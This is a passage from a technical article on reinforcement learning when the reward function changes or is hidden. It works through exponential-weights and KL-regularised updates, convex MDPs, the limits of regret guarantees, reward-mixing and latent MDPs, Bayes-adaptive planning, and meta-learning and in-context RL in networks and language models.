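The update in MDP-E has a simple closed form. Start with equal probabilities in every state. After one round, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(η·Q₁(s, a)). The next update multiplies this by exp(η·Q₂(s, a)), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. After T rounds,

π(a | s) ∝ exp( η · [Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_T(s, a)] )

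The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities in each state are rescaled to add up to 1. The oldest value in the sum has the same weight as the newest.

With only one state, Q_t(a) is the reward for a minus an amount that is the same for every action. Rescaling cancels this amount, so the policy depends only on the summed rewards. With several states, each Q_t also depends on the policy in use in round t, so the sum depends on past policies as well as past rewards. The resulting policy may not be exactly optimal for the average reward.

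The natural policy gradient leads to the same formula. Ordinary gradient methods limit how far the parameters move in each step, while the natural gradient limits how far the action probabilities move. Suppose that the policy stores one number for each action in each state and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. A natural gradient step adds to each number a multiple of the action's value, minus an amount shared by all actions in that state. The numbers therefore accumulate the summed values. (The plain policy gradient also scales each change by the action's current probability, so it behaves differently.)

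Many deep RL methods instead subtract a penalty for moving away from the previous policy π_k. In each state they choose the policy that maximises

Σ_a π(a)·Q_k(a) − λ·KL(π ‖ π_k)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is π_{k+1}(a) ∝ π_k(a)·exp(Q_k(a)/λ), which is the MDP-E update with η = 1/λ. Vieillard and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, use this to show that the KL penalty implicitly averages past action values. They classify Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), two well-known deep RL algorithms, as methods of this kind. In a fixed MDP the averaging is useful, because random errors in the value estimates tend to cancel out. When the reward changes, the same averaging preserves the influence of the old reward. These are results about exact solutions, and a neural network trained with a few gradient steps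 per update will only approximate them.

Many methods also reward randomness by adding a bonus equal to a coefficient α times the policy's entropy. Each update then multiplies the contribution of all earlier values by λ/(λ + α), so the plain sum becomes a moving average that gives less weight to older values. If α = λ/99, the factor is 0.99.

Averaging also depends on which policy the penalty measures distance from. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum when that policy is a fixed reference π₀ instead of the previous policy. The optimum is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where R is the current reward for response y and β is the strength of the penalty. Earlier rewards don't appear in this formula, so if a language model is trained against a series of reward models and every round is anchored to the original model,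 only the latest reward model affects the result, provided training reaches the optimum. If each round is instead anchored to the result of the previous one, the optimum depends on the sum of all the reward models so far.

In the three-action example, suppose the policy starts from equal probabilities, β is 0.1, and training reaches the optimum on reward 1 and then on reward 2. The final policy chooses Right 98% of the time with the fixed anchor and Middle 79% of the time with the moving anchor.

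Equal weighting is specific to KL divergence. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) replaces KL with a more general measure and finds that the policy then depends on the products of past action values as well as their sum. The products favour actions that have done well consistently. Here the product of the two rewards is 0.36 for Middle and 0 for both Left and Right, so Middle would gain further. The researchers report better results than with KL on their test problems, but say there is no concrete evidence yet of how the two parts work together.

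### The example round by round

Now suppose reward 1 applies for 100 rounds and reward 2 after that, and the policy uses summed rewards with η = 0.1. The table gives the sums and the resulting probabilities, rounded.

| Rounds of reward 2 | Sums (Left, Middle, Right) | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 60, 0 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 67 | 100, 100.2, 67 | 49% | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 100, 120, 100 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
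| 150 | 100, 150, 150 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 100, 180, 200 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

Left remains the most likely action for about 67 rounds after it stops earning any reward. Middle then leads until round 150 of reward 2, when Right overtakes it. The learning rate affects how strongly the policy favours the leading action, but not when the lead changes. But doubling reward 2 for every action would halve both delays.

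This slow response has almost no static regret. Over 100 rounds of each reward, a policy that starts with Left and always takes the action with the highest sum of past rewards earns 100 in the first half, nothing for the next 67 rounds, and 0.6 in each of the remaining 33, for a total of 119.8. The best fixed policy, always choosing Middle, earns 120, so the static regret is 0.2. Choosing the best action in every round earns 200, so the dynamic regret is about 80.

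The delay grows with the length of the first phase. The lead changes after about two-thirds as many rounds of reward 2 as there were of reward 1, and again after one and a half times as many. After 10,000 rounds of reward 1, the changes come about 6,667 and 15,000 rounds into reward 2.

Discounting old rewards, one of the forgetting methods used to track changes, removes this dependence. If each past reward loses 1% of its weight per round and the first phase is long, then after n rounds of reward 2, reward 1 has 0.99ⁿ of the total weight. The weighted average reward is then 0.99ⁿ for Left, 0.6 for Middle and 1 − 0.99ⁿ for Right. Middle takes the lead after about 51 rounds and Right after about 92, whether the first phase lasted a thousand rounds or a million.

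### Goals that need a changing reward

Some goals cannot be expressed by any fixed reward function, and training for them requires the reward to change. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies goals in which the agent minimizes a convex function f of its occupancy measure. (A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points.) Examples include visiting all states evenly and matching how often an expert visits each state.

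Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between room A and room B, and its goal is to spend equal time in both. If a fixed reward is higher for A, the optimal policy always goes to A. If the reward is the same for both, every policy is optimal, so the reward doesn't favor an even split. Zahavy and colleagues prove the general result using two facts. Every fixed reward function has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. For some convex goals, no deterministic policy is optimal.

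Their solution is a game between a "policy player", which learns to maximise the current reward, and a "cost player", which sets the next reward according to the average occupancy so far. When the goal is to visit the rooms evenly, the reward for a room is, apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of its share of past visits, so the less-visited room has the higher reward.

Suppose the first policy goes to room A 80% of the time. The reward is then 0.22 in room A and 1.61 in room B, so the second policy, which is the best response, always goes to B. The average of the two policies goes to A 40% of the time, and the reward becomes 0.92 in A and 0.51 in B. The third policy therefore always goes to A, the fourth always goes to B, and so on. After 100 policies, A's share of the average is 49.8%.

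Only the average meets the goal. Every policy after the first goes to a single room, so freezing the latest one would fail completely. To get the intended behaviour, the designer can pick one of the stored policies at random for each run, or compute a new policy from the averaged occupancy measure. Here, this policy chooses each room about half the time.

The guarantee that the method works also relies on static regret. Zahavy and colleagues show that the averaged policy falls short of the best possible value of f by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. With suitable algorithms, this bound shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds. The policy player can make a single learning update for each new reward instead of solving each MDP completely. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, although this comparison assumes that the cost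 player already knows how often each policy visits each state.

Several existing methods fit this scheme, including one form of apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. There, the reward for a state–action pair is how often the expert visits it minus how often the learner does. This reward changes as the learner improves, but the goal is still to match the expert.

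### Where the guarantees stop

The regret bounds for MDPs assume that the adversary is oblivious, meaning that the rewards do not depend on what the agent does. Yu and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. In their counterexample, the agent starts in a central state, goes left or right, and then returns to the centre. The adversary watches each choice and puts a reward of 1 on the other side, so the agent never receives any reward. In hindsight, either always going left or always going right would have collected a reward on about half the trips or more, so the regret per round never shrinks towards zero. In problems without states, by contrast, low regret is possible even against an adversary that reacts to the agent.

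Iterated RLHF breaks this assumption because each new reward model depends on responses the policy wrote. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) obtains guarantees against an adversary that reacts to the agent, if the adversary also follows a no-regret algorithm. Refitting a reward model to new human preferences does not ensure that it meets this condition.

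The guarantees also require fixed transitions. If the transitions change, so do the shares d_π(s, a), and step 2 of the proof fails. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, the 2004 conference version of Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour's work, shows that the problem then becomes computationally hard. It turns a logic puzzle into an MDP in which each state stands for a true-or-false variable and the action taken there sets its value. The transitions change so that the agent visits the variables of one clause, then those of the next. A fixed policy must give each variable the same value every time, so finding a good fixed policy amounts to finding a good solution to the puzzle. If an efficient algorithm could always earn noticeably more than 87.5% of what the best fixed policy earns, then P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

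That result uses deterministic transitions. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) instead assumes that the agent's starting position quickly stops mattering under every policy and every set of transitions. It analyses methods that keep a weight for each candidate policy, and leaves open whether any computationally efficient algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in this setting.

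Even when all the assumptions hold, the comparison is only with fixed policies. In the 200-round example, a policy that takes past rewards as input could switch to Right as soon as Left gave no reward, and would get a total reward of 199, compared with 120 for Middle.

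## When the agent cannot see which reward is active

The policy with memory did better in the 200-round example because it inferred which reward function was active. To see how much this inference can help, we can consider the best possible behaviour, leaving aside how a policy learns. Suppose that at the start of each episode the environment picks reward 1 or reward 2 from the three-action example, each with probability one half, and keeps it for all H steps. The agent knows both reward functions and their probabilities, but not which one the environment picked.

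### Policies that do not see their rewards

If the transitions do not depend on which reward function is active, a policy that does not take past rewards as input can do no better than maximise the expected reward, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. The argument is the same as for the best fixed policy.

Remembering past states and actions does not help such a policy, because an MDP with H steps always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. In the example, the best such policy chooses Middle every time and earns 0.6H.

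### What past rewards are worth

If the policy can see the reward after each action, it can start by trying Left. If Left gives 1, reward 1 is active, and the agent stays with Left and gets a total of H. If Left gives 0, the agent switches to Right and gets H − 1. The average total is H − 0.5.

| Steps H | Always Middle | Try Left, switch after a zero | Knowing the active reward |
|---|---|---|---|
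| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 60 | 99.5 | 100 |

With only one step, the agent has no time to use what it learns, so Middle is best. With two or more steps, trying Left first is better, and its advantage grows by 0.4 with each additional step. Starting with Middle would only delay finding out which reward is active, because Middle gives the same reward either way.

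The last column is an upper bound. As *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out, an agent that is uncertain about its environment cannot expect to beat one that knows the true model. Here, not knowing the model lowers the best expected result by 0.5, however long the episode.

The loss from having no memory is also limited. In *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021), the environment picks one of M MDPs at random for each episode, and the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of what the best policy with memory earns. A variant of the example comes close to this limit. Suppose there are M actions, and each gives 1 under one of M equally likely rewards and 0 under the others. Over H steps, a memoryless policy earns H/M on average. A policy that tries the actions in turn until one gives 1, then repeats it, gets (M − 1)/2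 zeros on average. With 10 actions and 100 steps, the memoryless policy averages 10 and the policy with memory averages 95.5.

### Updating a belief

When rewards are noisy, a single observation does not settle which function is active. The agent then needs a belief, which is a probability for each candidate given everything observed so far. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ in candidate m:

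b′(m) ∝ b(m) · T_m(s′ | s, a) · R_m(r | s, a)

T_m and R_m are the probabilities of the observed next state and reward if candidate m is active. The update raises the probability of candidates that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The belief and the current state together contain everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action. If the transitions are the same under every candidate, T_m has no effect and only rewards can change the belief.

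Suppose Left gives 1 with probability 0.8 under reward function 1 and 0.2 under reward function 2, Right does the reverse, and Middle gives 1 with probability 0.6 under both. If the agent tries Left and gets 1, its belief that reward function 1 is active rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it tries Left again, another 1 raises the belief to 0.94, but a 0 brings it back to 0.5. Left has a higher expected reward than Middle on the next step when this belief is above two-thirds.

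Noise makes testing less valuable. With two steps, starting with Left earns 0.5 on the first step and 0.68 on the second, for a total of 1.18, while choosing Middle twice earns 1.2. With three steps, starting with Left earns about 1.89 and choosing Middle every time earns 1.8, so the test is worthwhile. In the best three-step plan, the agent chooses Middle on the last step if the first two results point in opposite directions.

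### Formal models of a hidden reward

Several models describe this kind of uncertainty, all related to the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. A problem with a hidden reward becomes a POMDP if we treat the active reward as a hidden part of the state. The models differ mainly in when that part changes.

| Model | What is hidden | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
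| Reward-mixing MDP | Which of M reward functions is active | At the start of each episode, at random |
| Latent MDP | Which of M MDPs is active, including its transitions | At the start of each episode, at random |
| Hidden-mode MDP | Which of M modes, each an MDP, is active | At any step, with fixed switching probabilities |
| Bayes-adaptive MDP | The true reward and transition functions | Not during the task |

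The three-action example is a reward-mixing MDP with one state. A more practical case is a website whose visitors have different tastes. Each visit is an episode, and the visitor's type is hidden from the site.

Choi, Yeung and Zhang introduced hidden-mode MDPs in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* to describe environments that switch among a few recurring conditions, such as an elevator system's morning rush, evening rush and quiet period. The mode follows a Markov chain, so the chance of switching to another mode depends only on the current one. In the original, noise-free example, suppose the reward switches with probability q after each step. Choosing Left or Right always reveals which reward was just active, so a policy that repeats its choice after a 1 and changes sides after a 0 makes the correct choice with probability 1 − q on every step after the first.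 With q = 0.1, it earns an average of 0.9 per step. If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, the last reward doesn't predict the next one well enough, and the best policy chooses Middle. The rule "repeat after a 1, change after a 0" needs no explicit calculation of probabilities, so a policy can behave optimally here without storing a belief about which reward is active.

Choi and colleagues contrast their approach with algorithms that track slow changes by continual learning. Those algorithms must learn again even when the environment returns to earlier conditions, while an agent with a model of every mode only needs to recognise which mode has returned.

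Choi, Zhang and Yeung's method for learning a hidden-mode model from data infers the mode from state transitions, so it cannot distinguish modes that differ only in their rewards. It suits problems such as controlling an elevator, where passengers arrive in different patterns at different times of day. A hidden-mode model also needs fewer parameters than a general POMDP. For a traffic-light problem with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, the formulas in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (2001) give 393 parameters for the hidden-mode model and 1,152 for the equivalent POMDP. In the same paper, planning directly in the hidden-mode model took several orders of magnitude less time and memory than treating it as a POMDP.

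The model assumes that the agent's behaviour does not affect the mode, and reward-mixing MDPs make the same assumption about the draw of the reward function. Neither model fits iterated RLHF, where the agent's behaviour does affect later rewards. Choi and colleagues suggest using an MDP to model the mode switches when actions influence them.

### Making the belief part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP starts from a prior over reward and transition functions, which may include infinitely many candidates. It turns the problem of acting under uncertainty into an ordinary MDP by adding the belief to the state. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls the combined states "hyperstates". The agent does not know the true reward function, but it does know how its belief will change after each possible observation, so it can plan ahead. With known, shared transitions T and h steps left, the best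 attainable value is

V_h(s, b) = max_a Σ_r P(r | s, a, b) · [ r + Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′, b′) ]

Here P(r | s, a, b) is the probability of reward r averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after seeing r. In the noise-free example with equal odds, V₁ is 0.6. For two steps, Middle gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while Left gives ½(1 + 1) + ½(0 + 1) = 1.5. Left is better because the resulting belief lets the agent earn more on the second step. The equation has no separate bonus for exploration. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes a Bayes-optimal policy as one that reduces its uncertainty only so far as this raises the expected return within the available time.

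Solving this equation exactly is rarely practical, because the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With three actions and two possible rewards per action, there are about 60 million different ten-step histories. Exact planning in a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard, so it is believed to be harder than any problem in NP. Approximate planning is manageable when there are only a few candidates, because the belief is then just a few numbers. Kwon and colleagues cite an approximate method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of candidates but only linearly with the numbers of states and actions.

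Designers therefore use shortcuts, which can fail. One is to plan as if the current belief will never change, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as solving the "mean MDP". This amounts to averaging over the possible rewards. In the example, a planner that does this chooses Middle, which reveals nothing, so its belief stays at one half and it keeps choosing Middle. It earns 0.6H even though it updates its belief correctly after every step.

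Another shortcut, posterior sampling, draws one candidate from the belief and acts as if it were true. If the agent draws a new candidate at every step, it finds the right action after one try and averages H − 0.5. If it keeps the same candidate for the whole episode, it averages 0.5H. Either way, it never chooses Middle, because Middle is not optimal under either candidate, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0.6 when the episode has a single step.

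Zintgraf and colleagues, who train networks to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour, compare that behaviour with posterior sampling on a grid where the agent must find a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically. The posterior-sampling agent picks one possible square, walks straight to it, then picks another, often crossing squares it has already searched. Each agent had six attempts of 15 steps at the same grid. From the second attempt, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was, while the posterior-sampling agent needed all six attempts to do so.

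### Learning two rewards from their correlations

So far the agent has known the candidate reward functions. Now suppose it has to learn them over many episodes without being told which one was active. Estimating the average reward of each action is not enough. If we change the example so that Left and Right both give 1 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, the averages are still 0.5 for Left and Right and 0.6 for Middle. But after a zero from Left, the agent should now choose Middle for the rest of the episode. The earlier strategy of switching to Right would earn an average of only 0.5H per episode.

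The two versions differ in how the rewards for Left and Right are related. If the agent tries both actions in the same episode, the product of the two rewards is always 0 in the original version, but it is 1 in half of the episodes in the changed version.

Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, build a learning algorithm on this observation. They assume two equally likely reward functions and rewards of 0 or 1. If the agent could measure everything exactly, it would proceed as follows:

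1. For each state–action pair x, estimate the average reward p₊(x) over all episodes.
2. For two such pairs x and y, estimate μ(x, y), the average product of their rewards when both occur in the same episode.
3. Compute μ(x, y) − p₊(x)·p₊(y). This equals p₋(x)·p₋(y), where p₋ is half the difference between the chances of a reward under the two functions.
4. Find the values of p₋ that produce these products.
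5. Recover the two reward functions as p₊ + p₋ and p₊ − p₋, and plan with them.

In the original example, step 3 gives 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for Left and Right, so p₋ is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, and the rewards are opposite. In the changed version, step 3 gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the rewards rise and fall together. Reversing the sign of every p₋ only swaps the names of the two functions.

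In an MDP, some state–action pairs can never occur in the same episode, so the agent cannot measure their correlation and may be unable to recover the true reward functions. Kwon and colleagues prove that the agent can still find a near-optimal policy, because no policy can use the reward at one pair to decide what to do at another if it can never reach both in the same episode. Their algorithm explores a larger MDP whose state also records which two pairs the agent has selected for measurement, then looks for reward functions that fit all the measured correlations within their margins of error.

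For S states and A actions, the algorithm needs on the order of S²A² episodes, multiplied by factors that depend on the episode length H and the permitted error ε. With 100 states and 10 actions, S²A² is a million. They also prove that some problems require at least S²A²/ε² episodes, so no algorithm can improve the dependence on S and A. The algorithm's computing time is also polynomial.

### More than two rewards

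*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to any number M of reward functions, which need not be equally likely. Pairwise correlations are no longer enough, so the agent has to measure products of up to 2M − 1 rewards from the same episode, or up to H if the episode is shorter than that. The number of episodes is on the order of (SA)^(2M−1)/ε², leaving out other factors. With three reward functions the exponent is 5, so 1,000 state–action pairs require on the order of 10¹⁵/ε² episodes. With two equally likely functions the exponent is 2 instead of 3, because the averages and pairwise products already determine the products of three rewards.

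The 2021 algorithm could need up to 1/ε⁴ episodes when the two reward functions are hard to tell apart. Kwon and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε² by looking for any model that predicts nearly the same sequences of rewards as the true one under every policy, rather than trying to recover the true reward functions. A policy that is optimal for such a model is nearly optimal for the true one, even if the model's reward functions are wrong.

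Some growth in the exponent is unavoidable, because there are problems in which it must be at least of order √M. In these problems, one action is correct at each step, and every other action pays out like a fair coin. The rewards for correct actions also look like independent coin flips unless the agent takes every correct action in the same episode, when a slight correlation appears. To find that correlation, the agent has to try a large share of all possible action sequences. If each reward function pays out without noise, the exponent needs to grow only with the logarithm of M.

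Long episodes can make the problem much easier, because an agent that can try each action many times in one episode can work out which reward is active and group similar episodes together. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) focuses on short episodes in bandit problems, such as a website that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. With one step per episode, an ordinary bandit algorithm is optimal, because the agent has no later choice that the reward could inform. With more steps, the agent again needs the correlations between rewards in the same episode. The number of episodes required is polynomial in the number of actions, plus a term that grows exponentially only with the smaller of M, the number of possible reward functions, and H, the episode length.

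Learning is harder if the transitions may differ too. For general latent MDPs, *RL for Latent MDPs* proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy can take on the order of (SA)^M episodes. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm that, without further assumptions, needs a number of episodes that does not grow exponentially with episode length. The exponent in that number is proportional to 2M − 1. If two models predict nearly the same outcomes for every memoryless policy, they also do so for every policy with memory. The algorithm can therefore test its models with memoryless policies, although the optimal policy may need memory.

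These worst-case numbers apply to a learner that can never identify which function was active. Developers who change a reward function usually know which one scored each episode, even if the policy cannot observe this. In the 2021 work on latent MDPs, learning is much faster when the learner can identify the active MDP after the episode ends.

### Rewards used in training but never shown

If a policy has a long memory but does not receive rewards as input, the belief update has no R_m term. If the transitions are also the same under every candidate, the belief stays at the prior throughout the episode, and the best policy again maximises the expected reward. In the three-action example, it chooses Middle and earns 0.6H, even if H is a million and the policy remembers every action it has taken.

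A language model in RLHF usually cannot see which reward is active. Suppose a developer scored each response with one of two reward models, chosen at random, and the prompts gave no sign of which. The best policy would maximise the average of the two scores, even if each reward model gave its highest score to a different response.

The prompt can still hint at which reward is active. Before any action, the belief in candidate m is proportional to its prior probability w_m times the probability of the first observation under m. Suppose the two reward models are equally likely, but a certain kind of request makes up 30% of the prompts scored by the first and 10% of those scored by the second. Given such a request, the first reward model has probability 0.75. In the three-action example, this is enough to make Left better than Middle, even with a single step and no observed reward. But training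 may not produce a policy that uses such clues optimally. OpenAI's "Nerdy" instruction was a much stronger clue, yet the goblins spread to conversations without it.

The weights w_m are well defined when the environment draws a reward at random for each episode. If a developer instead trains on one reward model for a month and then replaces it permanently, there are no fixed probabilities for the policy to average over. How much the old reward model still influences the final policy then depends on the learning algorithm, including how quickly it unlearns behavior learned under the old reward.

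## Policies that learn to infer the reward

When the reward function is hidden, the best policy keeps track of which reward function is probably active. Ordinary RL can train a network to do this without anyone programming the calculation, and the network can then respond to a change of reward without updating its parameters. Whether a network learns to do this depends on its inputs and on how varied its training was.

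### Two arms that swap

A two-armed bandit is a problem with two actions, called arms. Suppose that at any moment one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and that these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose also that we train two networks on this problem with the same learning algorithm.

One network has no inputs, so it can only store a preference. If we train it to choose Left and then freeze it, it earns 0.1 per pull after a swap. If we keep training it, the algorithm has to reverse the preference after every swap.

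The other network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step it receives its last action and the reward that followed. We train it through many swaps and then freeze its parameters. After the next swap, it chooses the wrong arm a few times, gets zero reward and moves to the other arm. Only its internal state changes during this switch.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how many zeros it should take. Suppose the arms swap with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step. After a long run in which Left has mostly given a reward, the probability that Right is now better is about 0.0011 before the next pull. A zero from Left is nine times as likely if the arms have swapped, so it multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. The agent then adds the small chance of a new swap and repeats the calculation.

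| Failures in a row from Left | Probability that the arms have swapped | Expected reward from Left | Expected reward from Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The agent should therefore switch after four failures. It gains nothing by testing Right earlier, because the arms are exact opposites and pulling either one is equally informative. Each success before the switch cancels roughly one failure.

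An agent that follows this rule needs about five pulls to detect a swap and loses about 4 units of reward in the process. With one swap per 1,000 pulls, it averages about 0.896 per pull, compared with 0.5 for any policy that ignores its rewards. It also switches by mistake about once in 9,000 pulls, but it switches back after a single failure from the wrong arm.

The number of failures the agent should see before switching arms depends on how often the arms swap. If they swap on one step in 10, it should switch after a single failure, but if they swap on one step in 10,000, it should wait for five. The agent needs little more than a running count of failures and successes to behave this way.

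### How training produces a second learning algorithm

Researchers call this meta-learning, or meta-RL when the training uses rewards. An outer algorithm changes the network's parameters slowly over many tasks, and the network's internal activity comes to carry out faster learning within each task. *RL²* (Duan et al., 2016) describes this as using a "slow" RL algorithm to learn a "fast" one.

A policy can learn to infer the reward even if the outer algorithm doesn't represent reward swaps. Suppose the better of two arms, Left or Right, is chosen at random at the start of each episode. A preference for Left earns more reward than average in half the episodes and less in the other half, so the updates to that preference tend to cancel. A tendency to repeat an arm that has just given a reward earns more whichever arm is better, so the updates to that tendency add up.

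Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, demonstrated this by training a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on two-armed bandits. In each of 20,000 training episodes, the arms had new random payout probabilities and the network had 100 pulls. The researchers then fixed the network's weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. It had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard bandit algorithms, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may do worse.

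Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to the swapping arms. The payout probabilities always added up to 1 but jumped during the episode, rarely in some episodes and often in others, and the network got no direct signal of which kind of episode it was in. It again beat UCB and Thompson sampling, as well as a simple learning rule that used the best fixed learning rate. When they fitted that rule to the network's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in the episodes with frequent jumps, so the network had learned to adjust how fast it discounted earlier payouts, even with its weights frozen.

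The algorithm a network learns can also differ in kind from the algorithm that trained it. In a two-step task, the network's first choice led to one of two places, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. One place gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better place varied between episodes. Suppose the network reaches a reward by the unlikely route. A learner that repeats rewarded actions would make the same first choice again, but a planner would make the other choice, which is more likely to lead back to the reward. The network behaved like the planner, although its training algorithm did no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern could have other explanations.

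### How close trained networks come to the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on each of 14 small tasks (ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits), using episodes of 20 steps. The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the exact optimal solutions.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the recurrent network's internal state with that of an optimal agent. An optimal bandit agent can summarise its history by counting each arm's successes and failures. They trained another network to translate between such summaries and the recurrent network's state. Translating from the network's state to the optimal summary gave nearly the right actions, but translating the other way was less reliable. They suspect that the recurrent network stores more than it needs, such as the order of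 heads and tails when only the totals matter. A close match between states is weak evidence of learning by itself, because even untrained networks often achieved one on the bandit tasks.

The hidden quantity in those tasks stayed the same throughout an episode. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) tested whether networks can also detect an unannounced change. The networks predicted the next symbol in sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence consisted of segments generated by coins with different biases, with no markers between them. For two ways of placing the boundaries, the researchers compared the networks with exact Bayesian algorithms. The best training runs came close to these benchmarks for every type of network, including transformers, except that the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error in one setting.

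These networks received no reward, so the experiment supports only the inference in the swapping-arms example, not the choice of action. The experiment also shows that a network learns assumptions about how change happens. When the researchers tested networks on boundaries placed in a different way, the networks performed similarly to the exact algorithms designed for the original placement, which were no longer optimal either.

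### What training has to provide

A policy needs memory to infer the reward. Genewein and colleagues prove that a memoryless predictor, however large, cannot in general match the optimal one, because the correct prediction depends on what came before. A recurrent network's memory is its internal state, and a transformer's is its context. A network without either could still adapt quickly if training never stopped and its parameters settled where a few updates were enough to change its choice, but it would lose this ability if its parameters were frozen.

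The input also has to contain evidence about the reward. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from their network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, even on the easiest bandit.

Memory and reward information are not enough for a policy to learn to adapt if adapting would bring little benefit. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a bandit in which one arm always pays 0 and the other has an average payout that varies between episodes. This average is −1 over all episodes, so the uncertain arm is usually worse. The best policy never tries the uncertain arm if its average payout varies little between episodes, or if individual rewards are too noisy for the agent to learn enough in the time available to benefit. Trained networks followed this pattern closely. Some explored and then settled on an arm, while others always chose the safe arm, even in episodes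 where the uncertain one was better.

Near the boundary between these two cases, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The best policy there was to explore, but some of the networks never did. The same training conditions can therefore produce either an adaptive policy or a fixed one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that variety also has an effect in prediction tasks, where transformers stop behaving as if they had memorised the training tasks and start to generalise as the number of different tasks grows.

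Changes also have to happen often enough during training to affect the return. Suppose the network trains on the swapping arms in episodes of 100 pulls. A policy that finds the better arm at the start and ignores later swaps loses about 4 of roughly 90 units per episode. If the arms swap once in a million pulls, the loss is about 0.004, which noise in the training updates would probably hide.

Iterated RLHF, as usually described, does not meet these conditions, because the policy neither sees its reward nor gets credit for detecting a new reward model. By contrast, a coding agent that can run tests and read the results has evidence in its context about what will earn a high score.

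### In-context reinforcement learning in language models

A language model can receive past attempts and their scores in its prompt. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when those scores improve the model's later attempts without any change in its parameters. They disagree about whether current models do this without special training.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that policies do learn to infer the reward. One of their tests used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, they added the answer and its numerical scores to the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The scores came from a second copy of the same model, not from an answer key. Within 50 attempts at each problem, this method solved 90% of 100 problems, compared with 49% for independent attempts. Performance dropped when the researchers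 set all the scores to zero or kept only the three latest attempts. In a different model, they examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. They found that 29% of these heads responded differently to high-scoring and low-scoring answers, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same five earlier attempts at a programming problem and changed only the scores, which were true, reversed or random. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than it did without examples. In another 133, it improved, but reversed or random scores worked at least as well as true ones. True scores worked better than both alternatives in only 14.

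Their other measurements suggest that the models mostly imitate. Showing a model one of its failed attempts made it more likely to write the same program again. Changing an attempt's score moved this tendency in the direction RL would predict, but by at most about 14% as much as showing the attempt did. The order of the attempts mattered more than their scores. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt made the model reproduce it in 13.2% of its answers instead of 3.0%. Labelling every attempt a failure barely reduced copying. On the swapping arms, such a model could keep choosing Left because its context was full of Left choices.

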